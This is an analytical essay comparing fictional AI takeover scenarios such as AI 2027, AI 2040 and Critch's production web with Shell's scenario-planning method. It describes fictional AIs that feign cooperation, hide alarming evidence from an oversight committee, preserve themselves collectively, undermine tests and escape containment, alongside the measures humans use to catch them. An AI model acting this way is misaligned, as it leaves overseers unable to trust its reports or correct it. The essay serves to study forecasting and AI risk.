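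In Clymer's story and the Sable story, humans contribute to the disaster mainly by carrying on despite doubts and warning signs. This is hard to dramatize because on most days nobody has to decide to carry on. *AI 2027* dramatizes it by having a committee vote to continue, on a specific date and by a specific margin.

Making an AI the protagonist also changes the suspense. Readers know that U3 is only pretending to cooperate, and wait to see whether anyone finds out. Humans may still hold meetings and sign orders, but these matter to the plot as chances to catch the AI or as openings it can exploit.

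This makes the actor types in the first table less reliable towards the end of the race storyline. OpenBrain grants Agent-5 more autonomy in November 2027, so the table lists the company as the actor. But Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee, makes sure none appears, and supplies polished evidence that it deserves more trust. The committee still has the authority to stop Agent-5 but lacks the information that would give it a reason to.

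Making an AI the protagonist is also a way to avoid Abbott's problem with crowds. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note why they write about the many copies of Agent-4 as one character. They say the copies are more alike than the members of any human organization and far less divided into factions. An individual copy does not mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. If that is right, a writer can follow Agent-4 through the whole story without inventing a leader for it.

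The slowdown ending depends on humans breaking this unity. After OpenBrain locks the shared memory, half a million copies have to message one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about the same research. All of them claim that it is too complicated for humans to understand, but they cannot coordinate on the details, so their accounts are inconsistent.

The AIs differ in how much they need people to cooperate. Sable escapes, which gives its story a definite event, while Agent-4 stays in its datacenter because it expects OpenBrain to trust it to design Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that earlier discussions of takeover often had the AI break out, but they think the risk of detection would probably outweigh the benefits. They chose the outcome they considered more likely over a more dramatic one.

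Humans also play a larger part when the AI does not escape, because someone has to keep granting it access. This difference suggests different remedies. A reader worried about Sable may think first of stronger containment, but that would do little against an AI like Agent-4, whose owners keep giving it more authority.

### When the plot is a plan

AI 2040 starts in a similar world, but its American government makes good decisions. In Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, several alarming moments in the late 2020s convince American leaders that they are losing control of AI, but their analysts warn that if the United States stopped unilaterally, China would overtake it. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

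The two governments then track down about 98.5 percent of the world's existing AI chips and move them to datacenters that both sides can inspect. They let their AIs improve at the same pace during the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and spend several years using those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, once the governments are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

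In AI 2027, readers wonder what the committee will decide. In AI 2040, they know that America will choose well, so the tension is over whether that choice will work. China might hide enough chips to build a dangerous AI, or the treaty might collapse. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, quotes one of the safeguards, under which China builds its new datacenters in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each side would expect the other to seize its datacenters, so it would destroy its own chips first.

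This plot is more useful for finding weaknesses in a treaty than for finding out whether anyone would sign it. *Executive summary* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies but doesn't pursue the point because the scenario assumes that the United States acts in everyone's best interests. Kokotajlo doesn't think this is a safe assumption. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happened, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

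A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the scenario's politics needs more work. Both presidential candidates in 2028 try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and the commenter asks why neither ends up simply taking over the AI companies, which would be easy to explain to voters and has legal precedents. The question is a good one, especially since Kokotajlo's team had already imagined the pressure to do this in AI 2027, where the President considers nationalization in February and carries out a mild form of it in November of the slowdown ending. A wise government might still reject nationalization, but readers would learn more from seeing why.

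Whether the public seems to act in AI 2040 depends on the account. Alexander writes that when AIs take most office jobs, the electorate solves the problem with a "citizen's dividend," a regular payment to everyone. In *Executive summary*, America establishes the same payment, so the actor is a state rather than a population. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, but both accounts reduce this vast change in how people live to one policy.

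AI 2040 also branches, but its scenarios for alternatives to Plan A are shorter. These include Plan S, a lasting halt to developing more capable AI. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors says that the shorter scenarios are less detailed and end ambiguously, and that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. If detail makes an outcome easier to believe, readers will probably favor Plan A for reasons unrelated to its merits.

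The accounts differ most on who makes the central agreement. The announcement credits "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments," while Alexander has a president make the offer. In the podcast, Luisa Rodriguez refers to a "decision point that a president has in 2028 or 2029." Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the plan calls for "carefully reasoned interventions" over many years, which sounds much less like one decision.

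In the same interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo goes further and compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in each government constantly calling one another to work out the details. He does not expect the two sides to simply sign a big treaty and go home. This kind of cooperation is closer to a diffuse process than anything in the short retellings, although the officials would share a goal.

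Some of the difference comes from compression, since a sentence about the agreement can mention a president more easily than hundreds of officials. But Kokotajlo is mostly describing how the cooperation would run once it existed. Somebody would still have to make the first offer, and a president is a reasonable guess.

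## How Shell's scenario planning handles decisions

A writer could describe a situation in which somebody has to make the first offer, and leave the decision to the reader instead of guessing who would make it. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell have worked roughly this way since the early 1970s. They write a few contrasting scenarios and present none of them as a best guess, so these are not scenario forecasts in the sense that *AI 2027* is. They are still stories about the future, with actors who want things, but they leave out the reader's own decision.

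### Rain on the upper Ganges

In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, describes how the company developed the method. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that the future will be much like the present, so managers learn to trust forecasts in calm years and get no warning when conditions change.

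In Wack's alternative, planners first separate what is already bound to happen from what is still open. A predetermined element is a development already under way whose consequences occur in every scenario. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, its effects reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. People in Benares can anticipate those effects without forecasting the weather, because the rain has already fallen. A critical uncertainty is an open question whose answer matters enough to separate one scenario from another. One example might be whether the embankments at Benares will hold.

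Shell's first scenarios did little more than combine uncertainties. Its French company combined two questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. Wack found that these led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. A later set for the whole group varied taxes, economic growth and competing fuels. Senior managers didn't know what to do with it either, though they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. Wack noticed that they could judge a drilling project using theories and comparisons from geology, but the scenarios provided nothing similar.

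*The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Wack with creating the matrix technique that consultants now use by default, usually a grid that combines two uncertainties to produce four scenarios. Wack himself described a grid like this as an early attempt that he had to improve on.

### Oil states with interests and limits

Shell's planners made more progress when they studied the actors whose decisions determined the numbers. Wack calls oil producers, consumers and companies "the characters on the stage", and his team tried to work out how each would behave. Most of these characters are states, and Wack describes their interests and physical limits but says little about their leaders.

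The planners compared Iran's expected oil production with its expected discoveries. They projected that its reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink as production exceeded discoveries. A government in that position would stop trying to sell more oil and try to charge more for it. Wack adds that it could do this without being hostile to the West: "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

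Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. The oil companies' plans implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government could not usefully spend all the revenue, and inflation would erode whatever it saved. Indonesia, which had a large population and badly needed money, might gladly have pumped that much, but it did not have the reserves.

Together, these separate calculations meant that producers would supply less oil than the consuming countries expected to buy, even if none of them wanted a world shortage. This is close to the kind of emergent outcome that Abbott thinks stories misrepresent, yet Wack explained it without inventing someone who controlled it. It helped that only about a dozen producers mattered, so the planners could study each one, which they could not have done with ten thousand firms.

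Producers and oil companies were due to meet in 1975 to renegotiate a price agreement, and the producers came away with more money in all four scenarios in Shell's first group-wide set. The meeting was therefore only the date when the planners expected existing pressure to show, not a turning point.

In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. The Family A scenarios began with a disruption of the oil supply and differed in whether markets, governments or nobody dealt with it. In Family B the oil kept flowing, as most managers expected, and the scenarios showed what that would require. One version depended on three miracles: explorers would have to find huge new reserves in every promising region, producing countries would have to run down their oil to suit their customers, and the world, with no spare capacity left, would have to avoid wars, accidents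 and unexpected surges in demand.

Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves it needed. If there were four regions with independent chances, the probability that all four would succeed would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

In the conjunction fallacy experiments, adding a cause made an outcome seem more likely, but Wack used detail to make an outcome seem less likely. He listed the conditions for business as usual, which he called miracles, rather than telling a story in which each led to the next. Managers could then see how many separate things had to go right. A critic could list the steps of *AI 2027* in the same way, and a defender could reply by listing everything that has to go right for the next ten years to be uneventful.

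By 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as predetermined and had dropped Family B. Wack compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Wack did not know when the disruption would begin, how high prices would rise or how the players would react. His team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure what Shell would lose by preparing too early.

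### The decision that Shell's planners left out

Wack describes no scenario in which the outcome depends on a choice by Shell. He wanted managers to change how they saw the world. He thought planners could help demolish the old view, but managers had to build the new one themselves.

In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, Kees van der Heijden, who also ran scenario planning at Shell, compares testing a company's strategy against scenarios to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. He points out that an aircraft has to take off, land and fly in crosswinds, so designers test the model under all these conditions and change it where it performs badly. If a planner wrote the strategy into the scenarios, they could not be used to test it.

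In a 1996 book on scenarios, van der Heijden divides an organization's surroundings into two parts. The contextual environment is everything that affects the organization but is outside its influence, such as a foreign war or an aging population. The transactional environment consists of customers, suppliers, competitors and others who respond to the organization's actions. Scenarios mainly describe the contextual environment, while strategy deals with the transactional one.

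Trainers have turned this into a rule about which question to ask. *Scenario Planning and Strategic Foresight* (2021), a manual from the Asian Productivity Organization, warns against building scenarios around the question "What should be our 2025 alternative energy strategy?" and recommends asking instead what the landscape for alternative energy will be in 2030. Storytelling is the fifth of the manual's seven steps and options are the sixth, so the client considers its decision only after the stories are finished.

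That Shell's scenarios lack a decisive moment is therefore weak evidence of what its planners believed. They could have thought the board's next decision would matter enormously and still left it out, because their readers would soon have to make that decision themselves rather than watch a character make it, as a novel's readers do. The form of a scenario affects who acts in it, but not always in the way critics of takeover stories complain about.

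Whether a decision belongs in a scenario also depends on who is reading. In *AI 2027*, the vote on Agent-4 is part of the Oversight Committee's own strategy, but for a hospital in Lyon or the government of Brazil it is part of the contextual environment. A planner working for either of those would be right to include the vote, probably as a critical uncertainty. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their scenario for anyone to read, and most readers will never sit on such a committee, so leaving the vote to them would make little sense.

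Readers who have a decision to make can also reject the scenarios. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. A team there wrote three scenarios that accounted for growing commercial and foreign activity in space. At a retreat in 2006, the center's leaders rejected them because many considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. The leaders wrote their own scenarios around traditional destinations instead. The discussion did eventually contribute to new partnerships with industry, and SpaceX, a private company, began carrying NASA's astronauts in 2020.

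### Story lines and stock plots

Shell's planners did not object to storytelling. Van der Heijden calls a story line one of the most powerful ways to make complex events memorable. He also thinks that writing one can expose gaps. If a conflict looks likely but does not happen, the writer has to explain how people avoided it.

In the 1990s Shell brought in Betty Sue Flowers, a poet and English professor at the University of Texas, to edit its global scenarios. She had edited a popular book of interviews with Joseph Campbell, who argued that heroes in myths around the world go on much the same journey, but Shell's scenarios from those years are about whole societies. The 1995 set contrasts "Just Do It!", a world that rewards quick individual initiative, with "Da Wo" (Chinese for "big me"), in which countries and companies succeed by investing in long-term relationships.

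Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, listed stock plots for scenario writers in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). One is the Lone Ranger, in which a single hero or a small company takes on a powerful establishment. Another is Winners and Losers, in which rivals compete for something scarce and one side's gain is the other's loss. A third is Evolution, in which change moves slowly in one direction and people may overlook it until it is far along.

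*AI 2027* uses at least two of these plots. The race between OpenBrain and DeepCent fits Winners and Losers, and the officials' growing dependence on Agent-5 fits Evolution. The whistleblower could have been a Lone Ranger, but the scenario does not use that plot. Schwartz's list suggests that writers can find a familiar, though not necessarily exciting, plot for a diffuse process.

According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), which summarizes both of Wack's articles, he also worried that managers would pick the middle of three scenarios along one scale, or split the difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic one. His ideal was one scenario based on what managers already expected and two that described "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world."

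By that standard, the two endings of *AI 2027* are outcomes in the same world, since they share everything up to the vote. A set of different worlds might include one where AI research stops speeding up and another where twenty companies have systems as good as Agent-4.

Histories of scenario planning have made a hero of Wack. Harvard Business Review (2013) introduces him as a former magazine editor with a bent for Eastern philosophy and mysticism, and *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* quotes Schwartz calling him a "mysterious, elusive Frenchman". Both also credit his colleague Ted Newland. Salzburg Global reports that the first oil-price scenarios went to senior executives by mid-1971, around the time Wack arrived to get their attention. Wack himself warned readers against thinking that any one person at Shell could see the whole picture.

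### Mont Fleur

In 1991 and 1992, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, trade unionists, businesspeople and academics met for workshops at Mont Fleur, a conference center near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, from Shell's scenario team, led the discussions. The group wrote four scenarios that depend on the answers to three questions about the country.

1. Do the parties negotiate a settlement? If they do not, the result is Ostrich, in which the white government hides its head in the sand and the conflict goes on.
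2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If it is not, the result is Lame Duck, in which a weak coalition tries to please everyone and investors stay away.
3. Does the new government adopt economic policies it can sustain? If it does not, the result is Icarus, in which a popular government spends too much and the economy soars and then crashes. If it does, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, in which everyone rises slowly together.

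All three questions are branch points, because the group wrote out what would follow from each answer. The actors are governments, parties and voters, and no scenario has a named hero. A transition or an economic policy takes years of laws and budgets, so the outcome does not depend on a single vote.

The participants at Mont Fleur could influence the future they were discussing, whereas Wack's oil scenarios dealt with events that Shell had to cope with but could not control. Two of the participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became South Africa's finance minister and central bank governor. Because the group was discussing which course the country should take, it included its own side's decisions in the scenarios, much as *AI 2040* includes those of the American government.

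APO describes Mont Fleur as the most famous example of scenarios bringing groups together around a common vision. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright question whether South Africans gained much from it in the long run. They cite the country's declining position in an international corruption index and its rank of 105th out of 156 countries for happiness. Nobody knows how South Africa would have fared without the Mont Fleur workshops, so it is hard to blame them for these results or credit them with what went well. Cairns and Wright also mention a review of 23 other scenario projects involving local people, which found effects lasting more than a year in only two.

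### Whether Shell foresaw the oil shock

Much of scenario planning's reputation comes from the oil crisis of October 1973. During a war between Israel and several Arab states, ministers from oil-producing countries met in Kuwait, raised the price of oil by about 70 percent and agreed to cut production. In the usual account, which APO repeats, Shell was better prepared than its competitors because its planners had imagined such a crisis.

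Wack makes a more modest claim. The 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, about two years too late. In the months after the planners presented them, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on them. The 1973 scenarios did better, but Wack adds that any managers who still had doubts were convinced in October, when the disruption had already begun.

Shell's scenarios are less open than most to the objection that someone who writes six scenarios will usually have one that looks prophetic afterwards. Wack reports that his team considered Family A more likely in 1972 and abandoned the alternative the next year, though he was describing his own success twelve years later.

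Defenders often answer that foresight was never the aim. Harvard Business Review says that Shell's planners had "to some extent envisioned" the crises of the 1970s, but that their kind of scenario planning has never really been about prediction. That is a reasonable account of the method, but it means defenders cannot cite the oil shock as proof that it works. A better test is whether Shell made better decisions, and the record on that is mixed. strategy+business notes that Shell, despite its scenarios, still made costly investments that failed and still faced the Brent Spar affair of 1995, when it planned to sink an old oil-storage buoy in the Atlantic and gave up after protests and boycotts. It adds that most companies find it hard to base decisions on the scenarios they write.

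The oil shock is also relevant to whether stories about the future should include decisive meetings. The crisis came through a meeting of ministers that Wack's team had not predicted. The team had worked out why producers would want to restrict supply, and those reasons would have remained if the ministers had not agreed. But the war and the ministers' decision brought the disruption forward by two years, which mattered a great deal to a company building refineries.

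If AI development follows the same pattern, a scenario writer might identify the pressures correctly but get the date wrong. In a takeover scenario, the date could matter more than the pressures. Two extra years might be enough for researchers to find a reliable way to align AI systems, so a committee that could only cause a delay might still save everyone.

### When a company writes about forces

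Describing the future in terms of forces and environments can hide the writer's own power. Shell states that whether society meets its goal to decarbonize "is not within Shell's control" and that only governments can create the necessary framework. This is true but incomplete. No single company can decarbonize the world economy, but Shell is one of the largest oil and gas companies, and its investments and lobbying affect what governments find practical.

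Wack's own account shows that the boundary can move, since Shell was already trying to influence actors that its scenarios treated as part of the surroundings. After the 1972 presentations, Shell's management decided to advise the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption. The planners gave a series of presentations on how it would affect inflation and the balance of payments. They concluded that governments would react only after the event, and Wack remarks that the planners had not yet learned how to change governments' view of the world.

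Van der Heijden's wind tunnel analogy is the best reply to this criticism. Shell's executives know they have decisions to make, and leaving those decisions out of the scenarios helps the executives think about them. The reply is weaker once Shell publishes the scenarios. Members of the public cannot make Shell's investment decisions, so for them the company's choices disappear and only the choices of governments remain.

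An AI company could do the same by publishing scenarios that treat competition as a predetermined element. A company that is itself competing would then be telling readers that the race will continue whatever anyone does.

Cairns and Wright suggest that planners ask four questions about every scenario. The questions come from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, and the last is "Who gains and who loses; by which mechanisms of power?" Cairns and Wright concede that nobody has yet shown that this works in practice. A company can still answer the last question dishonestly, but readers can ask it too.

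A set of scenarios without heroes or decisive votes is not necessarily neutral, because the people who choose the scenarios also have some power. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that had to publish climate change scenarios. The scenarios used such different temperatures, data and assumptions that investors could hardly compare them, which left companies room to pick the futures that suited them.

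### AI in scenario sets

Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) extends the company's method to AI. In the scenario Surge, AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of economic growth. In Archipelagos, worries about borders, trade and resources hold technology back. Horizon starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and describes what the world would have to do to reach it.

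*The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025), a set of slides for Shell, describes a scenario called Surge in which AI "takes root" and governments give way on the security of hardware and data because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. The slide refers to governments as a group and doesn't attribute the change to any particular leader or summit. The Archipelagos scenario is similar. SAFETY4SEA's *Shell unveals 2025 energy security scenarios* (2025) describes countries in it as more focused on their own interests than on spreading AI together.

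Shell's summaries treat AI as a technology that spreads faster or slower and uses a lot of electricity. That may be all an energy planner needs, but it leaves out the possibility that AI has aims of its own, which is the subject of takeover scenarios.

Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same three worlds but makes Archipelagos gloomier. Economic growth is slower than in the previous version, countries pay more attention to energy security, and carbon dioxide emissions over the next two decades are about 10 percent higher. Warming in 2100 is 2.5°C instead of 2.2°C. Shell (2026) presents Archipelagos as a warning in a blog post on how to read the scenarios. So a scenario planner can warn readers without showing someone make a terrible mistake, although an extra 0.3°C is unlikely to alarm many of them.

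Governments have used similar methods for AI. In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, AI "Wild West", many different groups misuse moderately capable systems. In another, businesses adopt AI so widely that it disrupts the workforce and provokes a public backlash. This second scenario unfolds through the actions of many firms and workers. Both scenarios describe harm from AI, as *AI 2027* does, but unlike *AI 2027*, neither depends on a single vote.

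The most detailed comparison comes from *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published in 2025. CFG began with 25 factors that could influence AI, narrowed them to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The nine questions give 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

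The researchers then removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in any world where AI has not automated AI research. That rule alone eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, revised them with the help of 20 outside experts, and ended up with five main scenarios, most of which split into two endings.

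Several scenarios share an opening and diverge at what CFG calls a "distinctive event". Some of these events are not decisions. In The Plateau, one ending follows a large training run in 2027 with disappointing results, and the other follows a similar run that does better but leads to a world of cyberattacks. CFG does not assign probabilities to its scenarios because it wants policymakers to consider each one and the decisions that could lead to it.

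However, the method still left out diffuse processes, and a scenario grid can sideline ordinary people as effectively as a thriller can. CFG's list of 25 factors includes a public backlash, rising unemployment and more than a billion people using AI every week, but none of these is among the final nine. The researchers classed the backlash as too far "upstream", because it matters mainly through its effect on how likely other things are, and the other two as "downstream" consequences. They also say they deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular industries to limit how much policymakers would have to read.

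CFG's researchers had assumed in one scenario that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some expert reviewers thought that countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the researchers wrote both endings for that scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the experts who gave feedback, so any resemblance between CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* is weak evidence that either is right.

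### The committee vote in Shell form

The vote in *AI 2027* can be used to test what Shell's method would change. In the invented version below, set in October 2027, a planner prepares scenarios for the ten committee members.

The planner would ask what conditions a company with a system like Agent-4 will face by the end of 2028, some of which are already fixed. The planner would leave the decision about whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 to the committee.

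1. China has stolen Agent-2 and put its AI research under state control, so more than one developer will soon have a system like Agent-4.
2. The memo is public, so people will suspect the next system too.
3. AI already does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and employers will hand over more work as it improves.
4. Whoever is behind gains from a pause and whoever is ahead loses by it. Somebody will therefore be able to argue against stopping at every later meeting, as long as the race is close.

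The fourth element comes from asking what each side would want, as Wack's team did with Iran. It suggests that the committee will face the same choice again, perhaps every month, whichever way it votes in October.

The planner then chooses two critical uncertainties that the committee cannot settle by voting. One is whether tests can reveal that an AI system is misaligned before people depend on it. The other is whether governments can detect a rival secretly training a stronger system. Each has two possible answers, which combine to give four worlds.

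| World | Do tests reveal misalignment in time? | Can governments check on rivals? | What happens by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Day | Yes | Yes | Governments agree on limits and relax them for systems that pass. Employers stop using systems that fail. |
| Closed Doors | Yes | No | Each developer finds faults in its own system and suspects that its rivals are ignoring theirs. Companies cut repairs short to keep up. |
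| Held Breath | No | Yes | The limits hold, but nobody knows when it would be safe to lift them. Hospitals, banks and armies keep asking for small exceptions. |
| Night Drive | No | No | Good test results reassure everyone. Officials depend on AI a little more each month, and nobody can say when they lost the ability to switch it off. |

The committee can now test its options against the scenarios, as a designer tests a model in a wind tunnel. In Clear Day, stopping Agent-4 causes a delay of a few weeks. In Closed Doors, it gives OpenBrain time for repairs but may let DeepCent take the lead. In Held Breath, it removes the immediate danger, but the committee will have no good evidence for ending the pause. In Night Drive, it may gain only about two months before DeepCent has an equally dangerous system.

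Continuing to use Agent-4 can work in Clear Day and Closed Doors if OpenBrain acts on what the tests reveal. In the other two worlds, continuing to use it goes badly if it is misaligned, whether or not China can cheat. Opponents of a pause argued mainly about DeepCent's progress, but in half of these worlds OpenBrain's lead offers no protection from its own AI. A committee that saw this might spend less of the meeting on China and more on the quality of the tests.

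In Night Drive, humans lose control even though the committee votes to stop, a path missing from the published scenario. Gradual dependence on AI now appears in all four worlds, though it has little to do with the vote in the published scenario.

This version would still not fully satisfy Wack. It is a grid of two uncertainties, like the French one he found unhelpful, and the players' aims appear mainly in the list of fixed elements. A better version would examine OpenBrain, DeepCent and the White House as closely as Shell examined the oil producers. *AI 2027* does some of this, for example when the General Secretary offers concessions because he is behind.

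The rewrite also loses the dates and probabilities. Kokotajlo's readers can check his scenario against events month by month, but almost anything that happens in 2028 will resemble one of the four worlds. Van der Heijden rejects probabilities for unique events as untestable and meaningless, but the committee needs at least rough ones. If the members think there is a 1 percent chance that the tests will miss a dangerous fault, they may reasonably continue, but at 50 percent continuing would be reckless. Tetlock's experts became overconfident after thinking through several scenarios, so leaving out the numbers does not guarantee open-minded readers.

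The published scene also shows how a group of intelligent people could talk themselves into a disastrous choice, which the table cannot do. A real committee might learn more from seeing its own excuses in a story than from reading a description of the conditions it works under. Leaving out the vote makes it easier for the members to blame those conditions, as with the cuts in testing time.

Shell's method may also be a poor fit for the worst outcomes. Van der Heijden observes that few organizations would plan around a worldwide nuclear war, even though it is possible, because scenarios have to be practical planning assumptions. Human extinction is even less practical because no strategy performs well after it. A planner therefore has little reason to describe it, and the last row of the table stops before anyone dies.

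Agent-4 is the hardest thing to fit into the grid. Wack's method can handle actors with their own aims, but the oil states were outside Shell, while Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's research. In the table, tests either reveal misalignment or fail to, but in *AI 2027* a misaligned AI works to make them fail. It could also help a rival evade inspection or offer the committee advice. The two uncertainties would then depend on each other and on the vote, since a committee that kept Agent-4 running would give it more time to influence both.

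## How writers narrate changes that nobody decides

Shell's planners could leave a decision out of their scenarios because their readers were about to make it. A writer describing a change that nobody decides has no such decision to rely on, and needs another way to hold the story together. Writers on AI have tried at least six techniques since 2019. A good technique would show readers how the change works and keep them reading, but most of the six do one better than the other.

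### Years in place of a hero

*What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a chronicle with one entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the entry for 2022, treated it as settled, and then asked what would follow in 2023. No individual has a continuing part. Public excitement about AI is the closest thing to a recurring character. In 2022 "the hype is building", and in 2023 "the hype is insane now". It fades in 2024 and grows again in 2026.

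The technique works best where Kokotajlo describes a process in a few plain steps, so that readers can see how small acts add up to the result. In one passage, a chatbot offends some group, whose members share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training so that the chatbot gives a safer answer. After this happens with enough groups, chatbots consistently repeat a party line on politics. Kokotajlo also explains why the internet splits into a few large territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The AI systems that do this work are expensive, so small companies use Google's and accept the slant that comes with them.

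People make decisions in the chronicle, but Kokotajlo keeps them small. He writes that "someone had the bright idea" of making newsfeeds nudge users away from hate speech. The word "someone" suggests that another person would otherwise have thought of it. A thriller writer might have given the idea to an ambitious engineer, which would have let readers imagine a world in which she kept it to herself.

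The chronicle's entries are short and often funny, which makes it easy to read, but readers can't easily tell which of the many developments matter most. In a later note, Kokotajlo wrote that many readers who thought powerful AI was more than 20 years away seemed to find the story about right, without noticing how close it was to disaster. In his unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes over. This is only his impression, but readers would have found the danger harder to miss if the story had included a leaked memo or an emergency meeting.

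When he announced *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he had meant to continue *What 2026 Looks Like* to general AI and beyond but "chickened out". In a note on the earlier story, he said he found writing about takeover "difficult and confusing" and wanted to put the rest online first. The published years impressed Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, but they stop just before a takeover, which would have been the hardest test of a plain chronicle. By the time Kokotajlo wrote about a takeover, he had co-authors and war games, and the story included a committee vote. A plain chronicle may be unable to handle a takeover, or the subject may be hard to write about in any form.

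### Description without dates

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left out dates in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). The first part of the essay contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because trial and error can't determine what would be good for the society he wants.

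Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects easily measured goals to win more and more often. Companies, for example, pursue profit as a measure of the value they deliver to consumers. Eventually, he writes, this mostly means "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." People notice such problems and correct the measures. But the corrections become too complicated for humans to work out, so people leave that job to trial and error too.

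Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* has no protagonist. It describes the decline of an ability, as "human reasoning will become weaker and weaker" compared with automated reasoning. The essay contains little besides this mechanism, so the argument is short and clear but hard to picture. Bob and Alice, the voter and candidate in one example, are placeholders, and the election result doesn't matter. Kokotajlo thought Christiano's stories came close to what he wanted, but complained in *What 2026 Looks Like* that they lack dates, durations and almost any numbers.

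Christiano had a reason to be general, since he thought any precise vision of catastrophe was very unlikely. But without dates, readers have to guess the pace, and a story about people gradually losing influence, "going out with a whimper", sounds slow. In a reply to comments, Christiano said that the period could look quite brief to an onlooker, and that part one was misleading in that sense.

### The same ending with a different cast

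*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another. They stop using human banks because the banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is difficult to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't serving human interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

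Critch calls this network of companies the "production web". The name lets readers follow thousands of companies as though they were one character that grows up and turns on its makers. This gets around Abbott's problem, but it risks suggesting that someone controls the process when no one does. Critch recognizes this risk and says that treating such a process as an agent would cause more confusion than it's worth. He also puts quotation marks around "care" when he writes that competitive pressure doesn't care which jobs go first. He wants readers to look beyond the usual "cast" of agents in stories about the future.

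Critch's most unusual device is to tell the story four times with different actors, and humans die out each time. In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and Critch marks the words he has changed. In the third, some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. The fourth version begins with a digital currency and takes little more than a year.

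Critch's versions of the story all end the same way but change who does what, so readers can see that he considers no particular company or official essential. All the versions include competitive pressure, and comparing them makes this mechanism easier to see than one version would. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single changed vote leads to a different ending.

However, Critch wrote all four endings himself. A writer who believed that committees decide such outcomes could just as easily write four versions in which a different committee's vote saves everyone. Retelling a story this way shows what the author thinks the cause is, but it isn't evidence that the author is right.

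It is also tiring to read. By the second version, Critch skips passages and notes that the details are the same. The fourth version is the liveliest, and it is also the one in which particular actors stand out. A wealthy automated organization buys up real estate companies and builds free homes, and ten carpenters with robots can finish one every six hours. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Readers will probably remember these details better than the competitive pressure.

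### Institutions and parallel threads

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, presents a causal argument with hardly any story. The paper says that "the economy, culture, and nation-states" serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and take part in other ways. As AI replaces people in those roles, the incentive to serve people weakens. A change in one system also affects the others, since wealth influences politics, and culture influences both politics and the economy.

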